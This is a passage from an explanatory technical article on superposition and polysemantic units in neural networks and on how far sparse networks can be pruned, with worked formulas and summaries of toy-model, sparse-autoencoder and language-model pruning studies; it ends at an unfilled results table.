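The arrangement also depends on how common each concept is. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five concepts more common, the other directions moved away from its direction. When they made it rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the fifth concept. They suspect that such neat shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model.

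Sharing gets easier in larger layers. Two random directions in a thousand dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, a tenth of the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved how many concepts this kind of readout can correctly identify at once. With d units, n concepts and suitable directions, the readout works for almost all combinations of up to about d / log n concepts, and for every combination of up to about √d. Ignoring constant factors, a layer of 10,000 units with a million concepts could handle about 700 at a time in the typical case and 100 in the worst case.

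Whether concepts share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to put concepts that often occur together at right angles, where they don't interfere, and concepts that rarely occur together in opposite directions. This may be why polysemantic units often respond to unrelated things. But related concepts can also usefully share dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the days of the week, which a model may place in one small subspace because their cyclic order matters. Splitting the days into seven separate concepts would lose the information contained in their overlap.

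### How much room each concept gets

The pentagon treats all concepts equally. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide its dimensions among concepts of unequal importance. They measured the capacity of concept i, the fraction of a dimension it gets, by

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the concept's direction and the sum runs over all concepts, including i itself. A concept at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each corner of the pentagon has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, so the five together use up the two dimensions. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

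Giving a concept more capacity reduces the loss, but each addition usually helps less than the one before. In the best allocation, a concept gets a whole dimension if even the last bit of capacity it receives reduces the loss more than that bit would elsewhere. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss less than it would elsewhere. The remaining concepts share dimensions, with capacity divided so that a little more would reduce the loss equally for each of them.

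Scherlis and colleagues calculated this exactly for a network that has to add up the squares of its inputs, each multiplied by an importance vᵢ, with fewer units than inputs. For inputs with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the best allocation is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The number k is the kurtosis, which is the average of the input's fourth power, and λ is the value that makes the capacities add up to the available dimensions. The formula applies when k is above 3. For an input that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be +a or −a, the kurtosis is one divided by the probability that it isn't 0, so rare concepts have a high kurtosis.

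Suppose a network has two dimensions for four concepts, each present on one input in eleven, so k = 11. If the concepts' importances are 2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, then λ is 1 and their capacities are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The most important concept gets its own dimension, the middle two share one, and the network ignores the last. If k is 3 or less, the two most important concepts each get their own dimension and the network ignores the others.

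A rare concept can share units with little harm because it seldom interferes with other concepts, but it also contributes little to the average loss, so the network may not represent it at all.

### From a dimension to a unit

A concept can have its own dimension without having its own unit. Suppose a layer has two units, and two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we rotate both directions by 45°, each unit responds to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles and the next layer can rotate them back. Shi and colleagues therefore don't count a rotated code as superposition, even if its units look polysemantic. In the toy model above, the hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so every rotation works equally well and there is no reason for concepts to line up with units.

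Applying a ReLU to each hidden unit changes this. After the rotation, the directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The ReLU turns the −0.71 into 0, so the second concept becomes (0, 0.71). Measuring along the first concept's direction then gives 0.5 even when only the second is present. The unrotated code has no negative numbers, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Researchers call the units a privileged basis when something in the network's design makes their directions special in this way. This effect may also help explain why random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched far fewer labelled concepts than the units themselves.

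Elhage and colleagues tested this with ten concepts and five hidden ReLU units. Such small networks often get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each setting and examined the best one. When concepts were common, each unit represented one concept. As concepts became rarer, more of the units were polysemantic, meaning they represented several concepts, and some networks had both kinds of unit.

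A weakness of this model is that the hidden ReLUs don't help the network do its task. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden units biases, the network learned biases that kept the activations positive, where a ReLU has no effect. They then trained a network to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLUs, and concepts again lined up with units. Computing with shared units also takes more room than just storing concepts in them.

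### The choice of nonlinear function

Different nonlinear functions can lead to very different codes for the same task. van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, compared three such functions in networks that classified inputs. They developed a theory for very large networks and checked it by training networks for a long time with added noise. In one test, networks with at most 500 hidden units per layer learned three classes.

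| Function | Code | What the units do |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (no nonlinearity) | "analog" | every unit responds to every class, with different strengths |
| Sigmoid (rises smoothly from 0 to 1) | "redundant" | large groups of units respond to the same classes |
| ReLU | "sparse" | one unit responds strongly to each class, and the rest say little about the class |

The ReLU network has a localist code for the classes. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, it again had three strongly active units, one for each digit. This code also worked for new images.

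The penalty on large weights keeps the sigmoid network from concentrating its code in one unit. In these networks, the output is the average over all units of activation times outgoing weight, and training penalises the square of each weight. If a network has 500 units, each with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, the output is 1 and the squared weights sum to 500. A single sigmoid unit would need a weight of at least 500 to produce the same output, because its activation can't go above 1, and the square of 500 is 250,000. A single ReLU unit can reach an activation of 22.4, so it needs a weight of only 22.4, whose square is about 500. Concentrating the code in one ReLU unit therefore doesn't increase the penalty on outgoing weights. This doesn't explain why the ReLU network does concentrate its code, since the linear network could do so with the same penalty but spreads its code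 out.

Whether concepts share units also depends on the outputs the network is trained to produce. In one sigmoid network trained on three classes, most units responded to two classes each. The target output was 1 for the correct class and 0.5 for the others. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky lowered the 0.5 to 0.1, units that responded to a single class also appeared.

All three codes represent inputs from the same class similarly and inputs from different classes differently. Many studies of neural networks measure only these similarities, which are nearly the same whether one unit or half the layer represents a class.

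Ordinary networks may not have such tidy codes. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky adjusted the penalty on the weights to the size of the data set, which engineers don't usually do, and they think this was crucial. VGG-16 also uses ReLUs, but it seems to recognise ski resorts with units that it also uses for many other kinds of scene.

### Penalties on activity

A penalty on the squares of the weights doesn't favour any particular unit. A direction of length 1 spread equally over 100 units has weights of 0.1, and their squares add up to 1, the same total as for a direction along a single unit. A penalty on absolute values, called an L1 penalty, is 10 for the spread-out direction and 1 for the single unit. If training applies an L1 penalty to the activations, it rewards the network for representing each concept with as few units as possible.

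During training, the part of the loss that rewards accurate recovery makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount at each step. Large weights therefore grow while small ones disappear. As the direction approaches its full length, growth slows and more weights start to shrink, until only one is left. The remaining weight usually belongs to the unit that happened to match the concept best at the start.

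### Sharing by accident

If superposition were the only reason for polysemantic units, they should disappear when a layer has enough units for every concept. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives some support for this. In its experiments, networks with more units had more that represented a single concept, and many units did so even when there were fewer units than concepts. Once there were more units than concepts, adding units hardly improved the loss and mainly increased the number of single-concept units.

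Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic units can also arise when there are enough units for every concept to have its own. With an L1 penalty, each concept tends to end up in the unit that matched it best at the start. Because the starting weights are random, two unrelated concepts, such as dogs and aeroplanes, may start with the same best unit. If the unit's weights for them have the same sign, they interfere, and the concept with the larger weight takes over the unit. If the signs are opposite, the unit can represent dogs with positive values and aeroplanes with negative ones, as in the example with two concepts and one unit, and training does not push them apart.

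With n concepts and m units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of concepts. Each pair has a 1/m chance of starting with the same best unit, and half of the pairs that do have opposite signs. The expected number of shared units is therefore about n²/(4m). For 256 concepts, this gives 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers of these sizes roughly matched the formula. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,000 units.

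In these experiments, only one concept was present at a time, so two concepts could share a unit without causing errors. If unrelated concepts sometimes appeared together, the errors would push them onto separate units, and fewer would probably share a unit by accident. But most pairs of unrelated concepts rarely appear together in real data. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the units can have the same effect as a penalty. A polysemantic unit therefore doesn't prove that a network has run out of space.

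Some units may only look polysemantic because of how researchers define concepts. "Bank" can mean a company or the side of a river. A neuron that responds to both senses may simply detect the word, but a test that counts the senses as two concepts will classify the neuron as polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work on superposition overlooked this, and finds that shared word forms explain part of the apparent overlap between concepts in language models.

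### How the code develops during training

In the toy networks, concepts reach their final directions in jumps. Elhage and colleagues tracked the fraction of a dimension that each concept had during training. In a network where all the concepts ended up in opposite pairs, these fractions jumped between values, sometimes as two concepts swapped places, and the loss fell sharply at the same moments. Some networks also began with a linear solution, which merges concepts that occur together, and separated them later. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of large networks consist of many small jumps like these.

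In 2025, Xuyang Ge and colleagues followed concepts in real language models by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They used an SAE variant that learns one set of directions for many checkpoints at once. Most directions began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones tended to appear later. These results show when a concept becomes readable as a direction, but not whether the direction lines up with a unit.

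Training also changes the number of active units. In an untrained layer with random weights, a ReLU unit is as likely to receive a positive sum as a negative one, so about half the units are active for any input. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured the share of active units in trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. On average, 3.0% of the MLP activations were nonzero in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image model. Larger transformers had a smaller share of active units.

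Sparse activation, in which each input activates only a few units, is weak evidence that training gives each concept a few units of its own. Li and colleagues found the same sparsity when they trained networks with random labels, and even with random inputs. A network trained on random labels has no meaningful categories to learn, so most of its units must switch off for some other reason.

These measurements count exact zeros, which doesn't work for most modern language models because they use smoother activation functions than ReLU. One common function turns an input of −5 into about −0.03, which would count as active despite being nearly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead tested how much activation sparsity models can tolerate. They found similar patterns across model families, and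 larger models tolerated more sparsity. So modern models can still be sparse in practice, but how sparse depends on how much performance one is willing to lose.

### Few combinations of inputs

Another line of research uses "sparse concepts" to mean something else. Ren, Zhang and colleagues study how a network's output changes when they mask parts of the input. For a set S of words, they define the interaction as

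I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of words in the two sets, and v(T) is the output when only the words in T are visible. Suppose a network that rates film reviews gives a score of 0 when it sees nothing, −0.2 for "not", 1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". The interaction between the two words is −1 − (−0.2) − 1 + 0 = −1.8. This is the part of the score that neither word explains alone.

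A ten-word sentence has 1,024 possible sets of words. Ren, Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, only a small number of these sets have interactions that matter, and those interactions together reproduce the network's output for every way of masking the sentence. But because the calculation uses only inputs and outputs, two networks with identical outputs have identical interactions, even if one computes "not good" with a single unit and the other with thousands.

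## Does a sparse code mean that a network can be compressed?

A network may need most of a layer's units even if most of them are off on any given input. Two hypothetical layers show why.

Suppose a layer has a thousand units, each representing a different concept, and every input contains exactly one of those concepts. On every input 999 units are off, so the activation sparsity is 99.9%. But no unit can be deleted without losing a concept, because each is the only one that carries its concept. For example, if the unit for "lighthouse" is deleted, the network can no longer detect lighthouses.

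A layer might have a thousand units that are always on and all carry the same number, such as the brightness of a picture. Its activation sparsity is zero. If a unit in the next layer multiplies each copy by a weight of 0.001 and adds the results, it gets the brightness itself. An engineer can delete 999 copies and raise the remaining weight to 1 without changing the output for any input.

A unit can be redundant without being a copy of another. If three units have activations a, b and a + b, the third differs from the other two but adds no information. If its outgoing weight is 0.5, an engineer can delete it and add 0.5 to the outgoing weights of the other two. Pruning without loss depends on this kind of redundancy, and we can learn little about it from how often a unit is on.

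A unit that is zero on a given input contributes nothing to the next layer, so a program that can identify these units can skip their outgoing weights for that input. This could save a lot of computation in T5-Base, where about 97% of the MLP activations are zero. But the next input activates other units, so all the weights have to stay in memory.

Sparse layers can still look easy to prune if we measure only average accuracy. If the 500 rarest concepts together appear in 1% of inputs, deleting the half of the layer that represents them lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, although the network loses all 500 concepts.

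### Removing part of a shared code

In superposition, deleting a unit damages every concept whose direction uses it. In the pentagon, for example, removing one of the two dimensions leaves all five concepts on a single line.

Deleting a unit from a larger layer does less damage to each concept. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and represents many more concepts, each with a random direction of length 1. Deleting one unit removes, on average, 0.1% of each direction's squared length. Deleting half the units halves the reading for each concept, which the next layer can correct by doubling its weights. But the typical overlap between two concepts, relative to those readings, rises from 0.032 to 0.045. When several concepts are present, these overlaps add up to false readings, and as more units are deleted, the false readings become too large for the next layer to filter out. Pruning such a code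 may therefore do little harm at first and then damage many concepts at about the same time.

Shi and colleagues describe a network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 numbers with only 50 hidden units. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the numbers and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100, although its outputs were about a fifth too small. It then used five to seven units for each number, and each unit contributed to the outputs for ten to twelve numbers. The code for each number is therefore sparse, but deleting one unit would damage all of those outputs.

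Sparse inputs don't guarantee sparse weights. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on 100 on/off inputs with only three on at a time. For each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, the network had to report whether both were on, an operation called AND. In the trained networks, every hidden unit contributed to every output, even when there were as many hidden units as pairs, enough for each pair to have its own.

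In these networks, each incoming weight of a unit takes one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring all other inputs, their activations are:

| Inputs that are on | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
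| only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by four gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many units in each group. Deleting some units would make all 4,950 answers a little noisier. However, Newgas limited only the number of units and gave the networks plenty of weights, so there was little pressure during training to use fewer weights.

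### How many weights a computation needs

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how small a network can be if it has to compute with concepts as well as store them. Their main example is a network that computes an ordered list of m ANDs. The same architecture must be able to compute any such list when given the right weights.

The lower limit comes from counting. If the weights take up B bits in total, they have at most 2ᴮ different settings, so the architecture can compute at most 2ᴮ different lists. But m ANDs can appear in m! different orders, so B must be at least log₂(m!), which grows like m log m. For 1,000 ANDs this is about 8,500 bits. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must also grow at least in proportion to m log m. And if n units have a fixed number of n × n weight matrices between them, n² must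 grow at that rate, so the number of units must grow at least in proportion to

√(m log m)

A layer can represent m concepts with on the order of log m units if only a few concepts are present at a time, because it has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles. Computing features takes far more units. A network with n units can compute at most about n²/log n features. For n = 4,096, this is 16.8 million divided by 12, or about 1.4 million, using base-2 logarithms and omitting constant factors. The true ceiling could be several times higher or lower, so the growth rate matters more than the number. Doubling the units multiplies the ceiling by slightly less than four.

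The proof uses only inputs with two active features. So even when the input is extremely sparse, an architecture that can compute any list of ANDs needs many weights. The same growth rate holds if the network is allowed to get a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √m log m units. In the simplest version, each AND has its own small random set of units, overlapping with the sets for other ANDs. Both inputs connect to every unit in the set with weight 1, and each unit has bias −1. If both inputs are on, a unit outputs 2 − 1 = 1, and if only one is on, it outputs 0. Some units also respond to the wrong pairs, so the next step averages over the whole set and removes weak signals. Sparse inputs let ANDs share units, which makes the network smaller but also means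 that most units are needed for many ANDs.

Adler and Shavit present their result as a limit on pruning and on distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. Shi and colleagues object that this requires extra assumptions. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list in a large family, but one particular list may need far fewer weights. For example, if each AND combines two neighbouring inputs, one short rule describes the whole list. Pruning a trained model only has to preserve the function it has learned, and we can't infer from the bound how regular that function is. The bound is also weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

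*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a stored code needs for a network to read every possible AND of two concepts from it. If k of m concepts are present and k is small enough, the number grows only like k log m. For a million concepts with ten present, the leading terms of the formulas give roughly 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, depending on how one counts errors and sets the threshold. This small code does not contradict the bound, because the network that reads it is enormous. Every AND has its own readout unit, and a million concepts form about 500 billion pairs.

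### How much a network can lose before its loss rises

Adler and Shavit's bound starts from a family of tasks. In *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead started from one trained network and asked how few of its weights could be enough.

Let w* be the network's D trained weights, and suppose we accept a rise in the loss of at most ε. All the weight settings that meet this condition form the loss sublevel set. Pruning to k weights is possible if this set contains a setting in which only k weights are nonzero. To find out when it does, Zhang and colleagues assume that the loss near the trained weights is shaped like a bowl:

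L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss curves. In suitably chosen directions it reduces to D separate curvatures, λ₁ to λ_D. Moving a distance r in direction i raises the loss by ½λᵢr², so the furthest we can go is

rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

The sublevel set is therefore an ellipsoid, long in flat directions and short in steep ones.

Pruning moves the network a distance R away from w*, where R² is the sum of the squares of the removed weights. At this distance, direction i of the ellipsoid counts as rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²) of a dimension. This fraction is close to 1 if the ellipsoid is much longer than R in that direction, and close to 0 if it is much shorter. The ellipsoid's effective number of dimensions is the sum of these fractions.

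A theorem from geometry then says when the ellipsoid is likely to meet a random k-dimensional space. It almost always does if k plus the effective dimensions comes to clearly more than D, and almost never if the total is clearly less. Something similar happens in ordinary space. Two planes through the same point always share a line, because 2 + 2 is more than 3, but two lines through that point usually share nothing else. The smallest share of weights that can be enough is therefore

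k/D ≈ 1 − (1/D) Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²)

Suppose that 90% of the directions are flat, with r = 10, and the other 10% are steep, with r = 0.1. The share we have to keep depends strongly on the size of the removed weights:

| Distance R | Each flat direction counts as | Each steep direction counts as | Share of weights to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 10.8% |
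| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 55.0% |

When R is 1, the flat directions can be removed and the steep ones must stay, roughly as one might guess. Removing larger weights moves the network so far that even flat directions become a problem, which is a reason to remove the smallest weights first. Increasing the curvature a hundredfold has the same effect as increasing R tenfold. In practice, R also grows with the number of weights removed, so one has to find the k at which the two sides of the equation are equal.

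Zhang and colleagues call k/D the "pruning ratio", although it is the share of weights that the network keeps, so a pruning ratio of 2% means 98% sparsity. For eight combinations of image classifier and data set, their formula predicted ratios between 0.8% and 3.9%, and the smallest ratios that worked in experiments were between 0.8% and 4.3%. The average gap was never much more than half a percentage point. The formula is an estimate rather than a strict lower limit, because three networks needed slightly fewer weights than it predicted. One of them needed 1.7% of its weights instead of 2.1%.

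The agreement also depends on how Zhang and colleagues trained the networks. They used an L1 penalty, which left most weights tiny before any pruning. Removing those weights changed the network very little, which makes it more plausible that the loss stays bowl-shaped all the way to the pruned network. They acknowledge that their lower and upper limits no longer coincide when the removed weights are large. The calculation also treats the pattern of zeros as if it were a random space.

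Unit activity affects the formula's result through the curvature. When an input leaves a ReLU unit off, small changes to the unit's weights don't change the output, so that input adds no curvature for those weights. Other things being equal, the weights of a unit that is on for one input in a thousand have a thousandth of the curvature they would have if the unit were always on. The formula therefore gives a low score to weights that serve only a rare concept, such as lighthouses. Removing them does have little effect on the average loss, but the formula doesn't measure whether the network can still detect lighthouses.

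### What a pruned network costs to store

Keeping 1% of the weights doesn't shrink a network's file to 1% of its size. A million 16-bit weights take up 16 million bits. If pruning keeps 10,000 of them, their values need 160,000 bits, but the file also has to record where they belong. The number of ways to choose k positions out of D is the binomial coefficient C(D, k), so the positions need at least

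log₂ C(1,000,000, 10,000) ≈ 81,000 bits

This is about eight bits per surviving weight. The total is 241,000 bits, or 1.5% of the original. A simpler file format that gives each weight a 20-bit address would need 360,000 bits.

Recording the positions of the surviving weights offsets more of the savings from pruning when sparsity is moderate or the weights are less precise. At 50% sparsity, the positions take about one bit for each of the original million weights. With 16-bit weights, the file still shrinks from 16 million bits to 9 million, but with 4-bit weights it shrinks only from 4 million to 3 million. Deleting whole units avoids this extra storage because the remaining weights form a smaller table with no gaps.

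The positions of the nonzero weights also store some of the network's knowledge. Adler and Shavit's argument sets a minimum number of bits, and the bits that record positions count towards it. Their 1,000 ANDs need at least 8,500 bits, and 1,000 one-bit weights with eight-bit positions would provide 9,000. The argument therefore limits the size of the file more directly than it limits the number of nonzero weights, although this calculation doesn't prove that such a small network exists.

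### Superposition as lossy compression

Superposition is itself a form of compression, one that a network develops during training. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure how far it goes. They train an SAE on a layer and calculate each direction's share, pᵢ, of the total activation over many inputs. They then compute the entropy of these shares and turn it into a number of "effective features":

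H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
F = eᴴ

Bereska and colleagues measure superposition by ψ, which is F divided by the number of units N. If a layer of four units uses eight directions equally, F is 8 and ψ is 2. They interpret F as the smallest number of units that could carry the same features without interference. On this view, a layer with ψ above 1 has compressed its features so much that some information is lost.

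To check the measure, they trained 100 toy networks that represent 20 concepts with five units. The values from the SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with those calculated directly from the networks' weights.

Bereska and colleagues also compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. The reversal network, compiled from readable code, originally had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and they could safely remove many of the dimensions. Once there were fewer dimensions than effective features, performance fell and eventually collapsed, and ψ never rose above 1. They suggest that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features can't share dimensions. If so, the network could be compressed at first because it had redundant dimensions, but its lack of sparsity prevented further compression.

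A network can fit sparse concepts into fewer dimensions if it learns to share dimensions among them. But deleting units from a network that already gives each concept its own unit can't achieve the same compression.

Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues think that the networks stored each feature redundantly in several units, which protected it from dropout but left less room for other features.

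However, entropy gives little weight to rare features. If one direction has 93% of the total activation and seven others have 1% each, F is only about 1.5. Yet a linear readout would still need eight dimensions to keep all eight features without interference. F therefore seems a better guide to how a layer distributes its activity than to how many units we can remove. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks, because the absolute numbers depend on the SAE. They leave a formal link to model compression for future work.

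### Preserving the concepts

Pruning may fail because the network needs more weights or because the wrong weights survive. Kong, Adler and Shavit (2026), in *The feature-space alignment hypothesis for neural network sparsity*, tried to separate these explanations. They used networks in which they could describe the connections between concepts as well as those between units. Under standard pruning, accuracy collapsed at the same point that the connections between concepts diverged from those of the original network.

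They then built an "oracle", a procedure that chooses new sparse weights to preserve the structure of the concepts and doesn't have to keep any of the original weights. With the same amount of retraining, it recovered the lost performance on both logic and vision tasks at sparsities where standard pruning did badly. So at least some of the damage came from the choice of weights.

Suppose two concepts lie at 45° to a layer's two units, and the next layer gives each concept its own unit. The four weights between the layers are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, all equal in magnitude, and removing any of them mixes the concepts. If each concept also had its own unit in the first layer, two weights would be enough. Pruning the original weights one at a time can't produce this two-weight solution, because it requires a different code in the first layer.

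The oracle isn't a practical pruning method because it relies on knowing the concepts. But concept-level structure may also help explain "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can match the full network when reset to their starting weights and trained alone. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) found that in a toy logic task, the weights of such subnetworks correspond to positions among the concepts that are already close to their final positions before training.

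The evidence from language models is less clear. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared SAE directions in three small language models before and after pruning up to 60% of their weights. Directions that survived were no more important for the models' output than those that didn't. But SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 2–4% of their directions, so a direction that seems to disappear may be one that the second SAE failed to find.

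### The same weights in more units

The compression methods discussed so far remove parts of a network. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instead increased the number of units while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. They trained an ordinary dense network, then split each hidden unit into two or more. Each new unit received a different part of the original unit's incoming weights and a copy of its outgoing weights. Because the copies added weights, the researchers removed the smallest weights until the network had as many nonzero weights as before. They then trained the split network and the original for equally long.

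In one test, 32 on/off inputs were divided into eight groups of four, and the network had to report whether any group had all four inputs on. The original network had eight hidden units, and the other networks had 16.

| Network | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| original | 78.7% |
| split at random | 88.7% |
| split so that each group stays together | 99.4% |

Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions, meaning cases where one unit receives all the inputs of two different groups. Suppose we split each unit into α new ones and each group has k inputs. A new unit receives any given input with probability 1/α, so it receives all 2k inputs of two groups with probability of about α⁻²ᵏ. There are α times as many units, so the number of collisions changes by a factor of

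α × α⁻²ᵏ = α^−(2k−1)

For groups of four and a twofold split, this is 1/128. The approximation assumes that there are many inputs.

A random split can also separate inputs from the same group. With 32 inputs and eight original units, there is about a 43% chance that none of the 16 new units receives all four inputs of a given group. This may be why splitting at random helped much less than keeping the groups together.

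The gains also appeared with real images. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, random splitting raised the accuracy of a network with three hidden units from 63.5% to 79.8%. With ten hidden units, accuracy rose only from 85.2% to 86.1%. In a harder test with 100 kinds of object, the accuracy of a network with four hidden units rose from 32.7% to 51.3%. Grouping the inputs by how the original network used them worked about as well as splitting them at random, so Kong and colleagues suspect that their grouping method didn't find the real features.

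These results suggest that a network with many units and few weights per unit can work better than a narrow dense network with the same number of nonzero weights, especially when concepts have to share units. But the wider network has to store the positions of its nonzero weights, and it may not run faster unless the hardware handles sparse weights well. Kong and colleagues tested only fairly small networks, none of them a transformer, and the benefit shrank when the original network had enough units for its task.

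## How far can a trained network be pruned before something is lost?

Engineers have often removed 90% or more of an image classifier's weights with little effect on its accuracy. Large language models seemed more fragile, and until recently most methods ruined them between 50% and 70% sparsity. Much of that difference comes from how engineers choose which weights to remove and whether they retrain the network afterwards.

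### Choosing the weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It is quick and needs no data, but a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large activation.

Second-order pruning instead estimates how much the loss will rise when a weight becomes zero. LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced the idea in 1989 under the name "optimal brain damage". It uses the same bowl-shaped approximation of the loss as Zhang and colleagues' formula, so the estimated rise from removing weight i is

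sᵢ = ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction. A weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 scores 0.05, and a weight of 0.2 with a curvature of 10 scores 0.2. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.2 first, while second-order pruning would remove the 1. The formula can still underestimate the damage, because it treats each weight as if it were the only one to go. If two equal weights read identical inputs, removing both raises the loss by four times the score of one, not twice.

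Calculating the full curvature of a model with billions of weights is impractical, so the best-known methods for language models prune one layer at a time. They run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and record the layer's inputs X. Then they look for sparse weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to what the original weights W produce:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

One such method, Wanda, scores each weight by its absolute value times the overall size of its input on the calibration text. The square of this score equals the error from removing that weight alone. Another, SparseGPT, uses second-order information. Unlike Wanda, it also updates the remaining weights, as Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) note in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. Suppose a unit receives two inputs that are always equal, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Wanda removes the 0.4 and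 leaves the 0.6 unchanged, so the unit receives only 60% of its former signal. SparseGPT can raise the 0.6 to 1, which restores the full signal.

Both are one-shot methods, meaning that they prune once and don't train the network afterwards.

### Pruning and training in turns

Recovery training lets the remaining weights make up for the missing ones. At high sparsity it works better if the engineer removes the weights gradually and trains the network between cuts. A common schedule sets the sparsity at step t of T to

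S(t) = S_final × (1 − (1 − t/T)³)

If the target is 90% sparsity, the network reaches 52% a quarter of the way through, 79% halfway and 89% at three quarters. The cuts are large at first, when many weights are redundant, and small towards the end.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, combined this schedule with the score ½Hw² in a method called BEST. Instead of computing the curvature separately, they use a running average of squared gradients, which the training program already keeps and which roughly tracks the curvature in a well-trained model. BEST trains the network for 4,000 steps, removing weights every 40 steps during the first 2,000 and then only training the remaining weights.

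BEST also ranks all the weights in the network together instead of layer by layer, so some layers can lose more than others. Ranking them together works badly with magnitude pruning, because the typical size of a weight differs between parts of the network. In OPT-125M, a small model, ranking all weights by magnitude removed nearly all the weights from some of the matrices in the attention blocks at only 70% sparsity.

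### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis also came out of experiments with repeated pruning and training. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image classifiers, removed the smallest weights and reset the remaining weights to their values before training. When they trained the resulting subnetworks, many matched the full network's accuracy with less than a fifth of its weights. With new random starting values, the same subnetworks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large untrained network contains a "winning ticket", a small subnetwork whose starting weights happen to suit the task.

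However, researchers had to train the full network first to find out which weights to keep, so the discovery didn't reduce the computation needed for training. In larger networks, resetting the weights to their initial values often failed, and researchers had to use values from slightly later in training. The experiments also reveal little about how the original trained network works, because a small set of connections can learn the task but may do it differently from the original network after retraining.

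### The wall at 50–70%

Researchers usually judge pruned language models by perplexity. A model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity is another way to express its loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Its loss is therefore ln 5.47, or 1.70. Jang and colleagues pruned this model in several ways, giving the retrained versions the same amount of training as BEST:

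| Sparsity | Wanda | SparseGPT | Magnitude, then retraining | SparseGPT, then retraining | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
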